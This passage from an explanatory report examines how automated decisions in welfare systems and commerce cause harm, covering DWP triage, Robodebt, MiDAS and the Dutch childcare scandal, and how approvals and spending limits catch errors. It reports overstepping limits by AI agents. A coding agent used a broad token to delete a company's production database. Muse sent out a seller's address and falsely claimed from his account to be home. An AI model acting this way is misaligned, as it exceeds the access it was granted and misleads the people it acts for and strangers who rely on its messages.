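In 2024, the program had a precision of 15.3% and a recall of 79.7%. For every 1,000 urgent messages, it flagged 797 and missed 203. Those 797 were only 15.3% of the messages it flagged, so it must also have flagged about 4,400 that weren't urgent.

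The low precision is the smaller problem. Urgent messages are rare, so finding about one in every six or seven red messages is far better than opening messages at random. But if case managers work through the red messages first, they will reach the 203 urgent messages that the program missed only after handling 4,400 false alarms.

DWP doesn't say how many messages the program flags, so outsiders can't use these rates to work out how many people are affected. If the program flagged one message in every hundred, it would flag 20,000 a month. About 3,100 of those flags would be correct, and about 780 urgent messages a month would go unflagged.

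### How training labels can hide misses

The true recall may be lower than 79.7%. The program learned from old messages labelled by whether specialist staff had flagged them, and the staff had flagged only messages that contained certain key words. DWP acknowledges that urgent messages without those words may therefore appear in the data as non-urgent.

Suppose a claimant wrote, "We used the last of the baby's formula this morning and there's no money until Thursday." If none of those words was on the list, nobody flagged the message, and it is labelled non-urgent in the data. A program trained on this data learns that such messages can wait. If the same data is also used to test the program, leaving the message unflagged counts as correct.

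In an invented example, 1,000 urgent messages contain key words and 250 do not. The program flags 797 of the first group and 50 of the second, so it finds 847 of the 1,250 urgent messages, a recall of 68%. A test that used the old labels would give a recall of 79.7% and count the 50 flagged messages without key words as false alarms.

DWP doesn't explain who labelled the messages behind the 2024 figures. Case managers can now add and remove flags, and the department may have used their corrections as labels. That would catch some of the misses, but a busy case manager might deal with an urgent message without flagging it, which would leave it in the data as non-urgent.

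Staff could check the recall by reading a random sample of unflagged messages without knowing the program's answer, but the sample would have to be large. If almost 2 million unflagged messages included 780 urgent ones, a sample of 10,000 would contain about four. Staff could find more by reading mostly messages that scored just below the threshold, but they would still need to read some with much lower scores to find the kinds of urgent message that the program doesn't recognise at all.

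The program looks for particular words, so it can also miss an urgent message when those words are misspelled. DWP lists non-standard spelling as a risk. The program is probably more likely to miss urgent messages from people who have dyslexia or are still learning English.

### "Still read" but not necessarily in time

DWP's main safeguard against misses is that people still deal with every message. According to PublicTechnology, case managers read all 2 million, whether or not the program has flagged them. Unflagged messages go through the usual process, and case managers can add a flag to any they find urgent. DWP's staff guidance, *Journal messaging*, says that worrying messages should be flagged automatically, and that if one hasn't been, the member of staff must highlight that someone could be at risk.

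This means a missed message should still get an answer. But a person can correct the program's mistake only after opening the message, and the harm comes from the delay before that. If case managers read everything by the end of the day, a miss delays the reply by a few hours. If ordinary messages wait a week, the parent without formula gets a reply after the money has already arrived. DWP's record doesn't give waiting times for flagged or unflagged messages, so it's unclear which is closer to the truth.

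A case manager may also read a message less carefully if the AI agent hasn't flagged it. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough.

The tool may still be a clear improvement. Under the old process, even a message full of key words could wait more than a day to be flagged. The people whose messages the tool catches probably get help sooner, and it catches about four for every one it misses. It is not known whether the people it misses wait longer than before. Finding out would require comparing waiting times for urgent messages before and after the change, with the missed ones counted separately.

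### Scanning 25,000 letters a day

DWP also has software that searches paper post for people who may need urgent help, as described in its *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*. The software searches "whitemail", which is roughly anything that isn't one of the department's own forms. About 25,000 of these documents arrive each day. More than 20 million people in the UK, including pensioners, claim benefits or have applied for them, Booth reported in the Guardian (*White Mail The DWP's automated letter reader*, 2025).

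The software converts each scanned letter, including any handwriting, to text and removes personal details. A language model called BART then compares the text with a set of themes, such as suicide and self-harm, domestic abuse, or drug and alcohol misuse. It treats each theme as a statement about the letter and estimates whether the text supports it. This method, called zero-shot classification, doesn't need thousands of labelled letters to learn from, so the scanner avoids the problem with key words in the journal data. Each day it produces a list of people who may be vulnerable. An analytics team checks the list and passes cases to the offices or specialist teams that can help.

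The public evidence of the scanner's accuracy is thin. The developers tested it on at least 15 made-up documents per theme, some publicly available examples and two real letters with the personal details removed. DWP says the model handled the test data without failure, but publishes no precision or recall figures. A scanner that missed one letter in ten would still get all 15 right about a fifth of the time. The developers also used these documents to adjust the model's thresholds, which makes a good score on them less informative.

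After the launch, staff reviewed the scanner's results every day and adjusted the thresholds again. DWP reports that precision improved, but recall can get worse at the same time. If staff looked only at the letters on the daily list, they would have seen the false alarms but not the letters the scanner missed.

DWP says the scanner is an addition to its existing casework, which continues as before. Whether the existing casework protects someone whose letter the scanner misses depends on who does the extra work. If specialist staff with time to spare handle the daily list, the missed letter waits no longer than it would have without the scanner. If the list goes to the same people who open the ordinary post, they have less time for everything else, including the missed letter, as in the radiology queue.

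Claimants have little chance to notice a problem. The Independent reported in January 2025 that the department doesn't tell them about the scanner. An internal assessment said that people whose letters the scanner processes "do not need to know about their involvement in the initiative". Claimants who don't know that software sorts the post have no reason to state the danger plainly in the first line of a letter, or to phone when no answer comes.

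### Ranking by cost instead of need

A program can put people in the wrong order even when its predictions are accurate, if it predicts the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined the best-known example, a program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses. The program was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it ranked them by the predicted cost of their care.

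Sick people generally need more treatment, so cost seems a reasonable substitute for medical need, but it also depends on whether people can get treatment. Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes. One sees a specialist regularly and costs $10,000 a year. The other can't take time off work for appointments and costs $6,000. A program that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first patient higher, although the second may need the extra help more.

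In Obermeyer and colleagues' data, less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Because the program scored patients by their predicted costs, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers calculated that removing this gap would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. Correcting it required a different target, such as the number of chronic illnesses a patient had, because the program already predicted costs well.

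The journal tool has a milder version of this problem. DWP wants to find people at risk of harm, but the program learned to find messages like the ones that staff had picked out using keywords.

Even a well-chosen measure of risk may not show where help would do the most good. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* describes a model that identifies child maintenance arrangements that may soon break down, so that caseworkers can step in early. Under these arrangements, one parent pays the other towards a child's costs. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimates that early intervention keeps an extra 715 cases a month out of arrears.

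Suppose one of those arrangements has a 90% chance of breaking down, and a caseworker's call would reduce it to 85%. Another has a 50% chance, which a call would reduce to 20%. A list ordered by risk puts the first family ahead of the second, but calling the second prevents six times as many breakdowns on average. To rank families by the benefit of a call, the department would need to find out what happens to similar families with and without one, perhaps by making some of the calls at random.

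Having a case handled first can be a disadvantage. DWP is also testing a model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims its staff should review for fraud and error, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Here, a false alarm doesn't bring an honest claimant quicker help. It puts them under investigation, with the worry that their benefit may be suspended. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. It also found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error. That figure doesn't measure the new model, which is still on trial, but it provides a baseline for the model to improve on.

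## How one error becomes debt, lost income or a missed service

A fraud flag does not harm an honest claimant until someone acts on it. The harm usually builds in steps. Software produces a wrong result and enters it in a system of record, another program acts on the entry, other systems copy it, and a person ends up without money or a service they needed.

### From a wrong match to unpaid rent

In a hypothetical case, two women called Maria Silva live in the same city. One has worked at a bakery for three months, and the other is unemployed and claims benefits. An AI agent at the benefits office attaches the bakery's wage report to the unemployed woman's record.

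| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent records that the unemployed Maria earns €900 a month. |
| 2 | The payment program cuts her benefit. |
| 3 | The housing office's system copies the new income and cuts her help with rent. |
| 5 | The debt program calculates that she has received too much for three months and demands the money back. |
| 10 | Her rent payment fails and the bank charges a fee. |
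| 20 | A caseworker corrects the wage record. |

Only the first step was a mistake; every later program correctly processed the figure it received. The correction on day 20 may not reach those programs. The housing system may keep the old income until its next update, the debt stays until someone recalculates it, and the bank keeps its fee.

The copies also make the mistake harder to spot. A caseworker who doubts the wage entry might open the housing file, find the same €900 and take it as confirmation, although the figure came from the benefits office.

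### Estimating how many errors build up

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how many wrong entries a system makes before anyone notices:

errors = actions per hour × error rate × hours undetected

An agent with a lower error rate than a clerk can still do more damage because it works much faster. If an agent updates 200 records an hour and gets 1% wrong, it makes two errors an hour, or 128 between 5 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday. A clerk who updates ten records an hour and gets 3% wrong would make about 19 errors in the same 64 hours.

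Halving the agent's error rate would leave 64 wrong records on Monday, while having someone check its work at 9 a.m. on Saturday would leave 32. When a system works fast, an early check can prevent more wrong records than a more accurate model.

The formula gives an average, and very different risks can have the same average. If an agent handles 10,000 cases and has an independent 1% chance of getting each one wrong, it will make about 100 errors, and almost always between 70 and 130. If instead there is a 1% chance that a rule covering all 10,000 cases is wrong, the average is also 100 errors, but the actual number is either zero or 10,000.

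Language-model agents make scattered mistakes, and they can also repeat one mistake across many cases. An agency's agents probably all work from the same instructions, so a wrong sentence in them about who qualifies for a benefit could affect every claimant it covers.

### How Robodebt invented income

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, applied one faulty rule to hundreds of thousands of people. People on income support reported their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each fortnight's benefit on what they actually earned in that fortnight. The tax office had only a total from each employer, often for the whole year. The Federal Court of Australia explains in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) that Robodebt spread that total evenly over the period, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with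 the income the person had reported.

Suppose Tom earns A$1,500 a fortnight in a warehouse from July to December. He then loses the job and claims benefits from January to June. His income for the year is A$19,500, an average of A$750 a fortnight.

| | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Fortnights | 13 | 13 |
| Actual income per fortnight | A$1,500 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$750 | A$750 |
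| On benefits | No | Yes |

Averaging halves Tom's income in the months when he claimed nothing, which doesn't help him. It also adds A$750 that he never earned to every fortnight when he did claim.

The real benefit rules were more complicated, but suppose Tom could earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit and lost 50 cents for each dollar above that. An income of A$750 a fortnight would reduce his benefit by A$300. Over 13 fortnights, that creates a debt of A$3,900, even though Tom reported his income correctly and owes nothing. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the debt to A$4,290.

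The annual total of A$19,500 is also correct, so checking it with Tom's employer would not reveal the error.

Averaging works only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, analysed government data for the Royal Commission into the scheme. According to ANU Reporter, the data showed that almost nobody with income had completely stable earnings and many people were on benefits for only part of a year.

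### Taking staff out of the process

For years, officials had compared benefit records with tax data and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reproduces the Royal Commission's overview, describes this older process, in which staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, chosen as the most likely to contain an overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details.

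Under Robodebt, a mismatch led to a letter telling the person to explain it online. If they didn't respond, or if their explanation wasn't accepted, the system averaged their income and raised a debt. By late 2016 the scheme was sending 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files staff had previously reviewed in a year.

Recipients now had to prove that they didn't owe money, sometimes for periods five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months, and some of their employers had gone out of business. Officials also left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people to respond online.

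The system treated a failure to reply almost as an admission of the debt. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people got in touch, so officials could have expected many debts to be based on averaging alone. Letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked.

Responding could also lead to a false debt. When prompted to confirm their employer's figure, some people did so because it was correct for the year. Nobody warned them that the system would spread it over fortnights when they hadn't worked. By 27 January 2017, the system had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online process.

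The software also had bugs. It sometimes deleted income people had already declared, and it could count the same wages twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Fixing those bugs would have prevented some wrong debts, but not Tom's, because the software was averaging his income as its designers intended.

### From a database entry to a debt collector

Once a debt was in the system, the government could deduct repayments from current benefits, take tax refunds or recover money from bank accounts. It also used private collection agencies, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, and some people first learned of the debt from a collector.

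BBC's *Robodebt* reports that people took out loans, sold their cars or used their savings to pay. One woman told the Commission that she couldn't afford her daughter's medical expenses on the day a collector took money from her account.

Rhys Cauzzo, 28, died by suicide about ten weeks after a collection company began pursuing him over a A$17,000 debt. In that time, collectors sent him six letters and called him 13 times, according to The New Daily (2023). The government later reduced the debt to zero. The Commission found that at least three known suicides resulted from the scheme and was confident there had been others.

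### Three years of warnings

The formula for estimating errors assumes that they stop when someone notices. Robodebt continued for almost three years after its faults became public.

Government lawyers had raised doubts about averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. In December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers and social media were full of reports of people with demonstrably wrong debts. According to the Commission's overview in Tasmanian Times, the government should have abandoned the scheme or changed it drastically at the start of 2017. Instead, ministers defended it in the media.

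In April 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. Departments had withheld or misrepresented important facts during the investigation. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was sound, and the report became another record that people relied on without checking its basis.

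Some recipients won appeals because averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department recalculated those people's debts from other evidence but otherwise ignored the decisions, so the same rule kept producing new debts for other recipients. In August 2018, an outside law firm advised in a draft that the law didn't permit averaging, but officials never had the advice finalised. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged tax data in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General confirmed that such data couldn't establish a debt.

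The scheme eventually asserted unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. In January 2017, 99,404 people had averaged debts from the online process. If they were nearly all of those affected by then, stopping the scheme at that point would have spared about three-quarters of the total. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because the January figure leaves out people from the earlier manual version.

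### Refunds and two settlements

The unlawful debts came to at least A$1.763 billion, according to the Federal Court of Australia. The government recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 people, an average of almost A$2,000 each. The Royal Commission's totals are slightly lower. In 2020, the government agreed to refund what people had paid and cancel the rest.

Some people with unlawful debts had been overpaid and still owed money after officials recalculated their debts with better evidence. The 433,000 figure therefore includes everyone against whom the government asserted a debt without a legal basis, whether or not they had reported their income accurately.

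In 2021, the court approved a class action settlement of about A$112 million, an average of less than A$300 for each person who had paid. AAP values the settlement at A$1.2 billion, which includes refunds and cancelled debts.

The Royal Commission then uncovered documents suggesting that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. This led to a new settlement, which the court approved in June 2026. It provides up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier A$112 million. Of the new amount, A$475 million is for compensation and the rest is for legal and administrative costs. A litigation funder's A$35 million commission comes out of the compensation.

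About 116,000 people had registered by March 2026. Those who had repaid unlawful debts can generally choose a fixed A$1,750 without proving further loss. Others can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. People with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, these payments should begin in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

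The government lost money too. AAP reports that the scheme was meant to save A$4.7 billion but saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million.

### Michigan's 93% error rate

In Michigan, a computer system called MiDAS accused unemployed people of fraud. It flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state reviewed some of these cases and found that 93% of the fraud findings it checked were wrong.

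Software had a more direct role in the MiDAS case than in Robodebt. *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, in Government Technology, describes records that point to a serious fault in how MiDAS imported data. The system often accused people without all the information it needed. Officials let it run for almost two years without active human oversight, and it falsely accused at least 20,000 people.

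Multiplying 53,633 by 93% would probably overstate the number of false accusations. The state was also reviewing about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year and confirmed the rest. That rate still means almost half of the findings were wrong, but it is far below 93%, evidently because the reviews covered different mixes of cases.

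The law gave the state a financial interest in fraud findings. A state fund made up mostly of fines from fraud claims grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million, according to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database. MiDAS started in October 2013, so it can't account for all of that growth. Bridge Michigan reports that the state had also passed laws restricting eligibility two years before MiDAS began. The share of jobless residents who qualified for benefits later fell from 40% to 27%, but it's unclear from these figures how much of the drop was due to the laws and how much to the software.

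### When a missing receipt cost a year's benefit

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal depended less on software. The tax administration paid parents an allowance in advance, and they had to show later that they had paid their childcare costs. If a parent couldn't account for part of those costs, officials could reclaim the whole year's allowance. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove a €400 payment might have to repay all €10,000.

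A risk model scored applications, and staff examined those with high scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority found discriminatory in 2020. Other cases began with suspicions about a childcare agency, after which officials stopped the allowances of many of its customers.

Removing the model would have made the selection fairer, but a parent who missed one receipt could still have faced a huge debt. The Netherlands' highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Officials initially estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

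| Case | Software | Law | Officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Averaged income as designed and had some bugs | Required actual fortnightly income | Chose averaging, removed checks and ignored warnings |
| MiDAS | Accused people on incomplete data | Imposed fines for fraud and narrowed eligibility | Let the system run without active oversight |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Selected some parents for checks, partly by nationality | Allowed full repayment for partial errors, as courts read it until 2019 | Treated missing paperwork as fraud |

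Software contributed most in Michigan and least in the Netherlands. In Australia, the law would have protected people if officials had followed it. The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, allowed Cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed new legislation. Morrison rejects the findings against him and says he acted in good faith on his department's advice.

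### Stopping benefits before checking the flag

Robodebt demanded repayment of money people had already received. A fraud flag can also stop the next payment. In the UK, the DWP scores claims with a model and sends high-scoring ones to staff for review. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) shows that the department used to pause payments during the review. A false alarm could therefore leave an honest claimant without income before anyone had looked at the case.

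DWP no longer automatically suspends a claim when it is flagged, though staff still review flagged claims and the department can still suspend them. The senior civil servant Neil Couling told MPs that the department had changed course after feedback from claimants and elected representatives, according to the BBC's report *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*.

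A rough calculation suggests why the change matters. Suppose the model flags 100 claims worth £800 a month each, and reviews take two months. If 21 contain a payment error, the share found in the DWP reviews mentioned earlier, suspending all 100 leaves 79 claimants without £1,600 each that they were correctly owed, or £126,400 in total. Continuing to pay would risk at most £33,600 of public money on the other 21 claims. A more accurate model would narrow the gap, and DWP might never recover what it pays to a fraudster. But the 79 claimants need to buy food during those two months, even if they get the full amount afterwards.

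Real suspensions have lasted much longer. *Risky business* (Stevens, 2022) cites an MP who had heard from 29 constituents whose payments DWP had suspended, the longest for 11 months. It isn't clear how many of those suspensions began with a model's score. Jamie Thunder of the anti-poverty charity Z2K told Big Issue that suspensions can last for months even while claimants supply the evidence DWP wants, and that claimants can't formally challenge them.

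One of DWP's models checks requests for advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first Universal Credit payment. Its direct savings have been modest. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that it saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected, which is at most about £700 per request. The savings figure excludes any fraud the model deterred, but also the cost to honest people of delays and extra checks.

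### PocketOS and the missing bookings

A single action can harm many people when they all depend on the same record. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. In 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's main database. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that backups stored with the database were lost too.

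The agent was working on a task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, it used an access token with broad permissions to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The deletion took one nine-second call.

Rental firms lost access to their bookings. When customers arrived to collect vehicles, staff couldn't match them with reservations, according to TechRound, which relays Crane's account. New sign-ups also stopped working. Missing entries made customers with valid bookings appear to have none, unlike in Robodebt, where a false entry made people appear to owe money.

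Railway later restored the data and broadened its policy of waiting 48 hours before deleting data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. The data loss was therefore temporary, but a customer who missed a trip while the bookings were unavailable could not get that trip back. It is unclear how often this happened, because the accounts rely heavily on Crane and don't give the number of customers who left without a car. Some firms may have managed with emails or printed confirmations.

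The formula for counting errors is of little use here, because the agent made one wrong deletion. The number of people affected depended on how many firms used the database and how long they went without it.

### What money can and cannot repair

A wrong debt of A$2,000 is relatively easy to repair if the person paid it from savings, because the government can return the money with interest. If the person borrowed to pay, the government can also cover the loan's interest and any bank fees, but someone has to identify those costs first. A refund program that uses only the debt record will return the A$2,000 but not those costs.

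Harm can also be hard to prove when the hardship that caused it leaves victims without evidence. Under the 2026 Robodebt settlement, people seeking compensation for a psychiatric illness need an individual assessment, and the payment for that illness is capped at A$50,000. One objector pointed out that many victims couldn't afford medical help at the time, so they may have no records of their illness. The judge still considered the settlement fair overall, partly because continuing the case would have brought delay and risk.

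Some harms remain even when nobody disputes the facts. Back payments can clear a tenant's arrears, but after an eviction another family may be living in the flat, and the tenant's children may have changed schools. Compensation can pay for treatment now, but it can't reverse an illness that got worse while someone went without medicine. The same is true of a cancer found late because software put the patient's scan in the wrong place in the queue.

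People can claim under the new settlement if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death of someone with whom they had a close personal relationship, and they developed a recognised psychiatric illness as a result. The judge wrote that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate" for the suffering the scheme had caused.

Whether money can make up for an error often depends on when it arrives. If a benefit stops by mistake on the first of the month, a payment on the third may cover the rent. Six months later, the tenant may have lost the flat, and the same payment can help with the deposit on another only if they can find one. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that staff should not start or continue collecting a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows otherwise. This would give people time to correct a wrong entry before they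 had to sell a car or miss the rent, though it wouldn't prevent the entry.

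## Approvals, spending limits and stop controls

Correcting a wrong entry is slow and expensive once other systems have copied it, so organisations try to catch an agent's mistakes earlier. They can restrict what the agent can do, have a person check its actions, or look for errors soon after they happen. Each safeguard misses some kinds of error and requires time or money.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

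Suppose the printing firm from the invoice example has an agent that pays 500 invoices a month. If the firm gives the agent the owner's bank login, it can pay anyone. The firm could instead let it pay only suppliers on an approved list. This would stop a payment to a fraudster who sent a fake invoice, but it wouldn't stop the agent from paying Hill Papers instead of Hill Paper if both are on the list. An employee would also have to maintain the list, and new suppliers would have to wait for their money until they were added.

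With read-only access, the agent could match invoices to deliveries and report which were due, but an employee would have to make each payment. The agent then can't send money to the wrong place, but it also saves much less time. Read-only access still carries a privacy risk. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, points out in the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) that an agent with access to a credit card can take in the card's whole transaction history within seconds. Withdrawing access later doesn't take back the data the agent has already seen.

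An agent's access to credentials can also be limited. According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), the company's personal agent can log in to a service without giving its language model the password. This prevents a malicious web page from getting the model to reveal it.

A dedicated account limits the loss to its balance. But the balance can grow, as it did when strangers sent tokens to Lobstar Wilde's wallet, so a firm has to move surplus money out regularly. If it leaves too little, correct payments will fail.

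Spending caps need to cover totals as well as single payments. A cap of €1,000 per payment doesn't stop an agent from paying the same €900 invoice 50 times, at a cost of €45,000. A daily cap of €5,000 would stop it after five payments, but it would also block the firm's genuine €8,200 paper invoice. If employees keep raising the daily cap for bills like that, it will soon offer little protection.

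### What "Allow Always" allowed

In September 2026, the Toronto technology reviewer Matt Robb let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. Muse sold one of the items, a small Logitech keyboard, to a stranger and sent him to Robb's home without Robb knowing.

Reports conflict about the price. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, which describes Robb's screenshots, says he listed the keyboard for CA$15, and Daily Pakistan (2026) reports that Muse agreed to sell it for $10. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home*, a commentary on the case, gives both figures. They are consistent with each other and with Robb's complaint in a post on 27 September that Muse had "agreed a lowball price". Mint reported a price of $600, which is very unlikely to be right for a keyboard listed at CA$15.

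The times below come from a message that Muse sent Robb afterwards. *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) describes the screenshot of the message that Robb posted. The other details come from the commentary and from reports of Robb's screenshots.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| During setup | Robb entered his address as the pickup location. Muse asked for permission to send Marketplace messages, and he chose "Allow Always" instead of "Allow One Time". |
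| Before the visit | Muse accepted the buyer's offer and sent him the address. The buyer, Usman, said he would come between 8 and 10 p.m. |
| About 9:15 p.m. | Usman arrived with his wife and daughter and sent several messages. |
| 9:27 p.m. | Muse replied from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!" Robb was out. |
| 9:38 p.m. | Usman left and gave Robb a negative rating. |
| Later that night | Muse apologised to Usman from Robb's account and told Robb what had happened. |

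David Singleton, an executive on Meta's Muse team, first responded that in similar reports the company had consistently found that Muse followed instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer had already turned up.

Both accounts can be true. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Robb went through the agent's activity with Meta and learned that "Allow Always" covered a reply template containing his address. He had thought the permission only let Muse answer enquiries, and that Muse would check with him before accepting an offer or arranging a visit. Singleton said Meta's review found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb said Meta plans to make the prompt clearer.

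Robb had approved a way of communicating, but the effect of a message depends on its content. One Marketplace message can answer a question about the keyboard, while another can accept an offer or give out an address. According to SiliconANGLE, the software around Muse checks each action against the permissions the user has already given, and asks the user only if none applies. If the user has already given permission to send messages, this check can work as designed and still let the agent give out an address.

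Meta could offer separate permissions for answering questions, accepting offers, sharing an address and arranging a meeting. Robb might then have had to respond to three prompts to sell a $10 keyboard, which is more trouble than many sellers would accept. *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home* (Arntz, 2026) offers simpler advice, such as meeting in a public place and turning off automatic sending if you only want help writing replies.

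More prompts for Robb would have helped Usman only indirectly. Usman couldn't have known that software was writing the messages. Robb suggested labelling them "Sent By Muse", according to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* (2026). A label wouldn't have prevented the sale, but it might have made Usman doubt that anyone was home. The two men later cleared up the misunderstanding, and Usman came back and bought something else.

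### Why an instruction is weaker than a setting

After the failed pickup, Robb told Muse to check with him before agreeing to another one, and Muse replied that it would. Chatbots Behaving Badly reports that he also told it to stop sharing his address, but when he tested it with friends, it shared the address again.

An instruction like Robb's is only more text in the language model's input, and the model may overlook or misapply it. A setting enforced by ordinary software blocks the action whatever the model outputs. Robb would probably have been safer deleting the address from Muse's settings than telling Muse not to use it.

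Default settings matter because many people never change them. Starry Hope's *Meta Muse on Omarchy Linux as a Web App* (2026), a hobbyist's guide, found that Muse had two main permission settings in October, one for websites and one for connected apps, and that both defaulted to the less strict option. For connected apps, that option makes Muse ask before actions that "may share your information or make important changes", so the user depends on Meta's software to recognise those actions.

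### The case for approving every payment

CFAgentBench, the construction-finance test described earlier, has the strictest approval rule. In 278 of its task specifications, the agent should prepare a step such as making a payment, running payroll or signing a document electronically, then leave it for a person to approve. If the agent tries to go ahead on its own, it fails the task, even if the payment is correct.

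A correct payment should still count as a failure if the agent released it by itself, because the agent could release a wrong one in the same way. Companies commonly have one employee prepare a payment and another release it, so that a mistake or theft has to get past two people. Srivastava argues that this separation remains necessary however capable the software becomes, and that people should approve every payment no matter how confident the agent is.

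Some firms require two people to approve large payments. If each reviewer misses one wrong payment in five and they check independently, both will miss only one in 25. But if the second reviewer trusts the first and approves the payment without checking it, the pair will still miss one in five. Both are also likely to miss the same mistake if they read only the agent's summary, so they need to compare the payment with the original invoice.

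Reviewers can also introduce errors. The staff member whose unverified information moved Luna towards dismissal may have done this. Requiring approval for every payment causes delays, which matter most for wages and benefits.

### How often people just say yes

The main objection to constant approval requests is that people stop paying attention to them. The best figures on how people supervise agents come from software developers. Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%.

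Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. That can be sensible for code, which a developer can test and often restore to an earlier version. It is riskier for payments, because the money may be gone by the time someone steps in.

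In a 2026 engineering post about Claude Code's automatic mode, Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of permission prompts. This doesn't show that users are careless, because a careful reviewer would approve the same share if 93% of requests were reasonable. To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, an organisation has to include some requests it knows are wrong and count how many they reject.

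Researchers have run similar tests with other kinds of software and found strong automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments showed it was wrong.

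Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast X-rays with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

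These experiments probably overstate how often a careful finance clerk would be misled, because classifying an X-ray takes judgement, whereas a clerk can check the amount on the screen against the invoice. But a clerk who has already approved 200 correct payments that day may not bother to open the invoice.

Hospitals have long had trouble with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to prompts because there are so many. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of the alerts were unhelpful, so ignoring them was often right, but doing so may also have taught clinicians to dismiss the useful ones. *Permissions Pollution*, a Pixel Envy essay about prompts on Apple computers, offers no measurements but similarly argues that people shown repeated warnings either panic or start accepting them passively.

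### Checking fewer payments more carefully

Suppose five of the printing firm's 500 monthly payments are wrong. An employee who spends a minute on each payment needs more than eight hours to review them all. By the end, she is approving most payments with little scrutiny, and she catches only two of the five errors.

The firm could instead have a fixed-rule program release 440 routine payments, where the order, delivery note and invoice match and the bank account hasn't changed. The employee then has eight minutes for each of the other 60. If those 60 include four of the five wrong payments and she catches 90% of them, she finds 3.6 a month on average, in about the same total time.

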